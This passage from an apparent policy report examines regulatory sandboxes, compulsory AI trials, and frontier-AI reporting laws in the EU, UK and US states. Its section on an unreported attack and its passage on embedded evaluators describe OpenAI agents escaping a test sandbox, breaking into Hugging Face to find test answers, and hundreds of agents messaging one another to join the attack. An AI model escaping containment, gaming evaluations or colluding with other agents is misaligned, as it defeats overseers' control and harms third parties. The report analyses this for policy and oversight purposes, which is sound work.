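4. The FCA chooses a legal tool. It most often grants a restricted authorisation, which is a licence limited to the volume of business in the plan. It can also waive a rule, advise the firm on how a rule applies to it, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action.
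5. The firm sells the product to real customers under supervision.
6. The firm files a final report, then seeks a full licence, changes the product or drops it.

The safeguards depend on the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value interest-free, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover the loans. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds if the money went missing. In one trial of automated financial advice, customers received the computer's recommendations at once, but the firm told them not to act until a qualified adviser had checked the results.

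In the first year 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those ran trials.

### Did the British sandbox help firms?

The FCA reported that about 90 per cent of the firms in the first group that finished a trial were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40 per cent had attracted investment during or after it. These figures don't show what the sandbox contributed, because the FCA had no comparison group.

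Giulio Cornelli and co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, studied the same sandbox in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). After entry, firms raised about 15 per cent more on average than before, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50 per cent. Admitted firms were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

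A before-and-after comparison controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a better founding team. It controls less well for timing, because the FCA admits only firms that are ready to test, and those firms are probably also about to look for investors. Allen (2025), an American law professor, adds in the sceptical review *Regulatory Sandboxes* that Cornelli's team could not rule out a "stamp of approval" effect. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, the trial may add little, and firms the FCA rejects may find it harder to raise money.

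Hellmann and his co-authors tried to separate the two effects. They paired young firms from the first five groups with start-ups founded in the same year and industry that had never entered the sandbox. Across the 38 pairs in the fundraising comparison, sandbox firms raised capital in 17.4 per cent of quarters and the others in 12.8 per cent. But the sandbox firms raised capital less often after entry (16.2 per cent of quarters) than before it (19.6 per cent). After adjusting for industry and date, the researchers estimated a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

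On this evidence, the FCA picked stronger firms but did not make them grow faster, though the margin of error leaves room for a modest benefit. Cornelli's team found a rise of half, which would be nearly ten percentage points here and is hard to reconcile with these figures. Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to statistical method, since Cornelli's team let the effect of entry vary with each firm's characteristics. Until somebody reconciles the two studies, it is too confident to claim that the sandbox itself raises funding by 15 per cent.

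Hellmann's team found a more promising effect on firms outside the sandbox. When a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of the industry's other firms raised money a year later. The comparisons covered only about 20 industries, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to take off. But one plausible explanation for the effect is that later entrants could copy arrangements the FCA had already accepted. For example, an early crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own knowledge through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later entrants could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

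### What the regulators learned

In 2019 CGAP, an organisation that works on poor people's access to finance, and the World Bank surveyed financial regulators about their sandboxes and similar programmes. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* covers the first 28 replies. Most had started a sandbox to deal with a growing fintech industry (92 per cent) or learn about new products (80 per cent). Half said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox trials or similar programmes, on subjects such as crowdfunding and cloud computing.

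CGAP also looked at public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal rule changes. Both findings can be true, because regulators were describing their own programmes and the survey question covered more than sandboxes. Some may also have changed how they interpreted a rule without rewriting it, which would leave little public record. The average sandbox in the survey had taken only 13 applications, so the regulators had little to learn from.

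Allen gives three reasons to expect regulators to learn little even from larger programmes. The firms that apply are not typical of the industry. Officials work closely with the firms they supervise and may come to see problems from the firms' side. Regulators are also limited in how far they can share what they learn. Allen points out that the existing studies measure money raised and patents, which do not show whether regulation improved or whether the products helped anyone but their makers.

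The FCA learned about barriers to entry from trials that failed. Several firms couldn't run their trials because banks refused to give them accounts, and some banks appeared to refuse whole categories of business. Start-ups that wanted to sell their own insurance couldn't meet the initial requirements for insurers, even for a small trial. An official who only read licence applications would probably not have seen these barriers so clearly.

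Since then the FCA has tried to make trials more useful for policy. Its *Innovation Insights* (2026) describes a group of firms testing stablecoins (digital currencies tied to ordinary money) before new rules on crypto-assets take effect. A regulator that admits unrelated firms learns something different from each, but if several firms try products under the same proposed rule, it can compare them and see whether the rule is causing their problems. The report doesn't yet give any results from the stablecoin group.

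### When should a trial be compulsory?

Firms join fintech sandboxes by choice. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a regulator that can require a trial should do so.

Their model has one developer, one new AI product and two periods. The product harms people who don't use it, in proportion to the number who do, and nobody knows how badly. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or to a sample first, which the model calls beta testing. A larger sample makes it more likely that the harm becomes clear. With μ users in the sample, the chance of getting an answer is

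π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α, where α is less than 1,

until the sample reaches κ people, when an answer is certain. If α is one half, for example, a quarter of κ gives a 50 per cent chance. In the second period the developer can extend the release or withdraw the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people might use the product. Each would gain 10, and the harm to others per user is equally likely to be 4 or 20, an average of 12. A trial with 10,000 people would establish with certainty which it is. The trial period and the period after it count equally.

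| Policy | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −2 million | +3 million | +1 million |
| Test on 10,000 people, then decide | −20,000 | +3 million | +2.98 million |

The last two rows have the same period-two gain because in both there is a one-in-two chance that the product turns out well and a million people each gain 6. The trial is better because it provides the same information with a hundredth of the loss. If the expected harm were below 10, immediate release would be best, and a compulsory trial would only delay it.

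When a product hurts people who don't buy it, economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm. A tax on the actual harm would be enough if the developer shared the regulator's view of the risks, but Guerreiro and his co-authors assume that developers are more optimistic. A developer that expects harm of 6 per user would charge each user 10, expect to pay 6 of that in tax, and release the product to everyone immediately.

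The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of 12 in advance. That would stop the immediate release but would not reliably produce a trial of the right size. This does no damage in the example, because a trial of 10,000 people is enough to give an answer. But where each extra participant improves the chance of an answer, an optimistic developer will pay to enrol too many people because it expects good news. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers could reduce their tax by pretending to be worried.

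A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model is at least as keen to release as the regulator, so each enrolls as many users as the limit allows. After seeing the trial results, the regulator removes the limit or orders the product off the market. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

The case against taxes applies only to a tax charged at the same rate for each user. A tax that took all the revenue from users above the limit would work equally well, but it would in effect be a limit. A tax set at the full price of the product also works in the second period, when the regulator only has to stop a harmful release. Liability after the event has the further weakness that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

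The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer's optimism is correct, a compulsory trial keeps a good product from most people for a time. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much. Their model, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, leaves out rival firms.

The value of a trial also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator in the model has no use for a trial and permits the release when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Open-weight models don't quite fit either case. A developer could offer a model through its own servers first, learn from that, and publish the weights later, but this trial wouldn't show what people do with the model after they remove its safeguards.

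### AI sandboxes in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, or to share one with others, originally by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service, reports that in August 2025 only Spain had one running, five countries were setting theirs up, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had taken 12 high-risk systems, meaning AI for uses that the Act regulates strictly, such as hiring. Spain's AI agency drew on the trial in its guides to complying with the Act, which it published in December 2025.

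An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It gives countries until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also delays the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore leave firms four months to test before those rules apply.

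The AI Act's sandboxes also offer firms less than the FCA's do. A start-up can't sell most financial services without a licence, so even a restricted one is valuable. Most AI products need no licence, and the EU's sandboxes don't suspend the Act's requirements. A firm that follows its test plan in good faith escapes administrative fines, but it is still liable for harm to other people. Its exit report can help it show that it complies, but regulators may still disagree. Europe's approach only loosely resembles the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend based on their model, although they compare the two. Their regulator compels a trial and then decides on release, whereas an EU firm can skip the sandbox and go straight to market.

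National authorities must report on their sandboxes every year. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a route from trial to rule in which national authorities and the EU's AI Office collect the evidence, standards bodies can use it to write technical tests, and the European Commission can adjust the rules within its powers. The paper argues that some legal uncertainty is useful during this process, because engineers and regulators have to work out together what a vague duty such as "robustness" means in practice. Firms join a sandbox mainly to escape that uncertainty, so their wish for a quick answer may conflict with the regulator's wish to learn.

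The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller firms (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The Commission's original proposal aimed it partly at products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, which would bring it closer to frontier AI than any national sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the amendments on wider sandbox access and real-world testing to 2 August 2026.

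Utah has gone furthest with regulatory sandboxes in the United States. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which can reduce a firm's penalties or give it time to correct a breach, normally for a year with one possible extension. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. In 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health data. The office's work informed that law, but the law passed within months of the agreement, so the office's consultations probably influenced it more than trial results did.

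In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews repeat prescriptions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. This is close to the staged release in the economic model, except that the state fixed the conditions for the second stage in advance.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill from September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules for two years, renewable up to a total of ten. A company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. The office would tell Congress each year how often rules had been waived or modified. Those counts would show which rules companies find inconvenient, but not whether waiving them harmed anyone. The bill is only a proposal, so it has no participants or findings.

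In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily relax specific rules so that firms could test AI in fields such as health care and transport. The proposal contained no trial results, and the government asked for evidence until January 2026. Other British sandboxes already take AI firms. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and AI tools for early experiments, received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17 per cent, or about 22.

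No study of an AI sandbox is yet comparable to the two studies of the FCA's fintech scheme. Allen thinks the fintech record is a poor reason to suspend legal protections for AI. That objection applies more strongly to the SANDBOX Act than to the EU's scheme, which suspends very little.

### Would a sandbox work for frontier models?

Small trials often miss rare harms. If a harm occurs with probability p each time someone uses a product, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which is 5 per cent when np is about 3. So a trial with no incidents shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Doctors who found no errors in 250 prescription renewals could still be reviewing a system that makes a dangerous mistake in 1.2 per cent of cases. A trial of 10,000 users with no incidents could miss a harm that affects 3 in every 10,000, which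 would be 300,000 people if the product had a billion users.

The worst risks of a frontier model may not grow with the number of users, although the economic model assumes they do. One criminal who gets expert hacking help from a frontier model could do more damage than a million ordinary customers. A supervised trial probably wouldn't include that person, because firms and regulators choose participants they trust. Having experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave is a better test of such dangers, and it doesn't require customers or relaxed rules.

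Frontier developers release their products worldwide, but a national regulator can supervise a trial only in its own country. Financial regulators tried to coordinate trials across borders through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Allen reports that 38 firms applied in its first round, nine passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. Applicants had to satisfy the conditions of every country they wanted to operate in. The network hadn't run a second round when she wrote.

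There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to compare a group of similar firms, as the FCA hopes to do with stablecoins. These developers also have less need of a case officer to explain the law. Some already limit early access voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of the voluntary testing that their model predicts. But Anthropic chose the participants and decides when the release widens. Under their model's recommended policy, a government would see the results and could refuse a wider release. A regulator that only wants information could get it from reporting duties, or from independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, without relaxing any rules.

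Sandboxes fit products built on frontier models much better than they fit the models themselves. A bank or a clinic has a known set of customers, the regulator understands most of the possible harms, and the firm can switch the product off. Nearly a third of the 2025 applications to the FCA's main sandbox and its advice service involved AI. The FCA admitted Count Finance, which tested a fully automated financial adviser while the regulator monitored the algorithm's performance. Such trials can show whether advice is suitable, but not whether the underlying model has a dangerous ability that no customer uses.

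### Who gets in

Choosing which firms to admit to a sandbox is a decision about market structure, even if the regulator doesn't think of it that way. In 2025 the FCA accepted about a dozen firms to its main sandbox, 13 per cent of applicants, compared with about a third in the first year. If investors see admission as approval, the regulator is helping those firms compete against the rest.

The FCA's help has mostly gone to newcomers. In 2025, 87 per cent of applicants to its sandbox or advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and the spillovers in Hellmann's study suggest that other firms followed them into the market. The EU also aims to help small firms, giving them free and priority access to its sandboxes. But the FCA often rejects products that have become conventional, such as peer-to-peer lending. A firm that arrives late with such a product has to use the ordinary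 licensing process, so it benefits only if the regulator has published what it learned from earlier trials.

A sandbox also can't lower an entry cost that comes from another company. The start-ups that couldn't qualify as insurers became intermediaries and sold policies underwritten by established insurers, so they entered the market as partners of the firms they might have challenged. An AI start-up in a sandbox would still depend on its model and cloud suppliers.

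The length of the relief matters as much as who receives it. If a rule costs each firm $1 million a year, a six-month waiver gives a participant a $500,000 advantage over a rival that has to comply. A ten-year waiver, which the SANDBOX Act would allow, is worth $10 million, and a large company with a legal department is better placed to apply for it and keep renewing it. The regulator can end the advantage sooner by deciding after the trial to either change the rule or enforce it for all firms.

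## What can regulators learn by requiring AI companies to report?

Firms choose whether to enter a sandbox, so the regulator running it learns little about the firms that stay away. An information mandate covers every company above a set size. In the earlier worked example, the mandate's purpose was to let a regulator that waits notice consolidation in time. The reporting laws that American states have passed for frontier AI instead require information about dangerous models and accidents, and almost none about the market.

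### Six kinds of information duty

| Tool | What it reveals | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | How a company plans to manage risk and what its tests found | Cheap, but the company chooses the wording |
| Confidential reporting | Matters a company won't publish, such as risks from unreleased models | The public can't check it, and the agency needs experts to interpret it |
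| Incident report | What went wrong and when | Depends on the legal definition and on the company noticing |
| Audit | Whether the company did what it promised | Fees, staff time and exposure of secrets; the company pays the auditor |
| Whistleblower protection | What managers left out | Reaches only what employees know and dare to report |
| Compulsory market study | Contracts, investments and other commercial terms | Months of legal work, and the results date quickly |

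An auditor can catch a company breaking its published plan only if the plan is specific enough to check the company's conduct against. Whistleblower rules have similar gaps. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of serious incidents, so it doesn't cover a salesperson who overhears something about that risk. It also requires large developers to give the protected employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

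### Four American texts and a European code

California's *SB 53* came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

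Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

All four texts require a large developer to publish and follow a framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that California also requires the plan to cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. With each new model, the developer publishes a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk tests. It also sends the government confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company.

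Europe relies more on confidential reports. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers give their safety framework and a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where needed to reduce risk. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

| | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent checks | Maximum penalty |
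|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
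| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest | $1 million per violation per day |

All four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The state penalties are small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than one day's sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could pay $30 million for filing a report 30 days late.

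Illinois and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both require an annual audit of whether the developer has kept its published commitments. A company could pass by following a weak plan. The FRONTIER Act therefore also requires a check on whether the plan is good enough, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. These developers would hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

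The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody knows those probabilities yet, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. Officials would still learn regularly what the company had withheld, because the bill would require the verifier to describe any limits on its access.

New York's legislature also considered audits and whistleblower protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law includes neither.

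### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from hacking switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had reasoned that it might store the answers to the test.

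SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same test, so they wouldn't have required a report either. The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it causes harm.

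KQED adds that California's law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But if California's wording matches New York's, the exclusion covers only deception by a model during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a prosecutor would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

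What regulators learn depends heavily on how a law defines the incidents companies must report. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes hurt anyone, the count under the state definitions might be zero. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could be more than 80 or some other number, because the act doesn't define "loss of control".

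Defining such terms can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The reporting deadline also helps only if the company knows about the incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident gives it an incentive not to look for one.

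As a remedy, OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring of new models for serious incidents while they are still in training or testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such monitoring costs much more than filing a report. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power.

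Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat" if it eventually applied to smaller developers. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it opposed state rules and warned that early-stage companies couldn't absorb the costs. Both concerns could be valid, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold. As long as monitoring is required only of companies with revenue above $500 million, start-ups don't have to pay for it until they reach that size.

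Regulators can get more incident reports without heavier penalties, as they have in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so pilots gain by reporting near misses. None of the frontier AI laws gives developers a comparable reward, though the state laws keep incident reports out of public records.

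### What the laws have produced so far

The clearest result of reporting requirements is a set of published frameworks. California keeps no register of them because the law only requires each developer to post its own. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before the requirement took effect.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the company's own framework required the safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group would have had no basis for its accusation if the framework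 had not been published, but the dispute also shows how much a company gains from loose wording.

Nobody outside government knows how many incidents companies have reported. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require a summary by January 2028. Since only a handful of companies file, officials will have trouble giving useful detail without identifying the company involved.

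The state's main enforcement action has taken another route. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarises the accusation as deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

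Most of what the state has learned about the 80 episodes therefore came from an investigation, not from the reporting law. But the state alleges that OpenAI stonewalled it, answering the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. Attorneys general in other states have also sought answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

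An investigation needs a reason to start, and this one began because Hugging Face detected the break-in and both companies disclosed it. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, but others may have had them too. A broadly defined reporting duty could cover companies that don't disclose failures voluntarily.

### The federal rule that lapsed before it began

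The United States came close to requiring AI companies to report in 2024, under the proposed rule that Winter and Bullock compare to an occasional email. President Biden's executive order had called for the reports in October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey before proposing the rule in September 2024.

The proposal would have required a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

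The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. That is much more work than sending an occasional email, but its cost would be tiny compared with that of training a frontier model.

The large developers didn't object to the basic idea, but its legal basis was disputed. The bureau relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to provide information so the government can judge whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. The bureau had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. Critics said Congress had never meant it to support continuing oversight of a commercial technology. A defender could answer that models able to find unknown software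 flaws plainly matter to national defence. No court settled the dispute before President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

A president can revoke a reporting duty created by executive order in a day, with no review of whether it was useful. The FRONTIER Act would make reporting a statutory requirement, but it has no equivalent of the cluster reports, from which the government would have learned who owned the scarcest input in the AI market.

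### What the safety laws leave out

To judge whether the market is consolidating, a regulator needs to know who the large developers are, who owns them, how many customers each has, and on what terms they obtain computing power. The safety laws provide only the simpler parts of this information.

| Question | Do the frontier safety laws ask? | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many large developers are there? | Yes. Illinois will publish a list, as would the FRONTIER Act | OECD counts |
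| Who owns them? | Partly. Private companies must name owners of 5 per cent or more | Company announcements and securities filings |
| What share of customers does each have? | No | Company figures, which aren't comparable |
| What do compute contracts require? | No | The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study |
| Who has exclusive access to models or chips? | No | The same study, and merger reviews |
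| How often do customers switch? | No | Britain's cloud inquiry |

The ownership disclosure rule in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act could be useful because cloud companies hold large stakes in some private developers. It also covers people who owned 5 per cent within the previous five years. Once a developer is publicly traded, the rule covers only owners of 50 per cent or more, but American securities law already requires owners of more than 5 per cent of a listed company to disclose their holdings.

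The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has examined contracts between cloud providers and AI developers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic, and in January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

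The study found that, besides shares in the developers, the cloud companies had obtained rights to part of the revenue, rights to be consulted, and in some cases control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services, and the partners shared sensitive technical and business information. No framework or incident report would have revealed these terms, which the staff warned could make switching harder and limit other companies' access to computing power.

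The study took a year. Four days after its publication, Microsoft announced that it was giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right to be offered the business first. A single study covers only one period, and companies in this market can change their terms within a week.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had the same trouble. It began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided only in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had not moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. By then OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. In 2024 the authority reached similar decisions on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. A merger review is a poor substitute for regular reporting because it examines one deal and stops once the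 legal question is settled.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission may learn a good deal about safety from the subpoenas, but nothing reported about them suggests that it is updating its study of the partnerships.

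A short confidential form could fill much of the gap. Each large developer would report its revenue by type of customer, its main suppliers of computing power, any exclusivity or minimum-spending terms in its contracts with them, and how many large customers had left. Companies already have most of this information, so reporting it would cost little compared with an audit. Nobody has tested such a form for AI, and companies might classify customers in different ways.

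Publishing companies' answers in full could raise prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, probably because the few suppliers could see and match one another's prices. Three cloud companies that could read one another's contracts might also match prices, so a regulator should keep the details confidential and publish only totals.

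### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently given outsiders more access than any American law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access.

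OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Evaluators can find things that an incident report would miss. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An incident report under the New York or Illinois law needs only a date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and, in New York, whether the model was in internal use.

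Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't send them away, but the law keeps their findings secret. METR can publish its findings, but it can't compel Anthropic to change anything, and it has access only by agreement with the company. A company under commercial pressure could narrow such an agreement or let it end, and developers with more to hide can avoid making one.

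METR's presence at both companies should make them easier to compare than if each had a separate auditor. But a mistake in METR's methods could then affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers. To monitor a similar risk among its licensed verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit agency to report each year on the state of the verifier market and the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

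### Secrets, paperwork and the power to act

Companies' first objection is that they would lose trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to disclose what data they train on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection has some force against public disclosures, which competitors can read, but much less against confidential reports, provided that the government can keep them safe.

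The frontier safety laws already keep much of what developers report confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Developers may also redact what they publish. In Illinois, even the attorney general receives only a redacted audit report. The FRONTIER Act seems inconsistent, because one clause gives the Commerce Department a redacted audit report and another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts.

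The number of reports should be manageable, since ten large developers each filing a summary every three months would send an agency 40 a year, but understanding them is harder. California sends its reports to an emergency services office and Illinois to its emergency management agency, neither of which was created to judge machine-learning research. New York is setting up a dedicated office in its financial regulator and charging the developers for its costs. That office must review every incident report, but the law does not require it to review the quarterly summaries, which may matter more because they describe risks before anything goes wrong.

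Companies may also write reports that make them look good, or change their behaviour to improve the figures. In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. An AI developer could likewise improve its record by testing less or promising less.

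The state laws add to the second temptation because they penalise a company for breaking its own framework, and a vague promise is hard to break. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. The finding doesn't show that SB 53 was the cause, and competition is at least as likely a reason. The FRONTIER Act would limit how far a company could lower its own standard by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

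Information also has little value to an official who can't act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The three state laws are similarly limited, since they penalize failing to report or to follow a framework, but not releasing a dangerous model.

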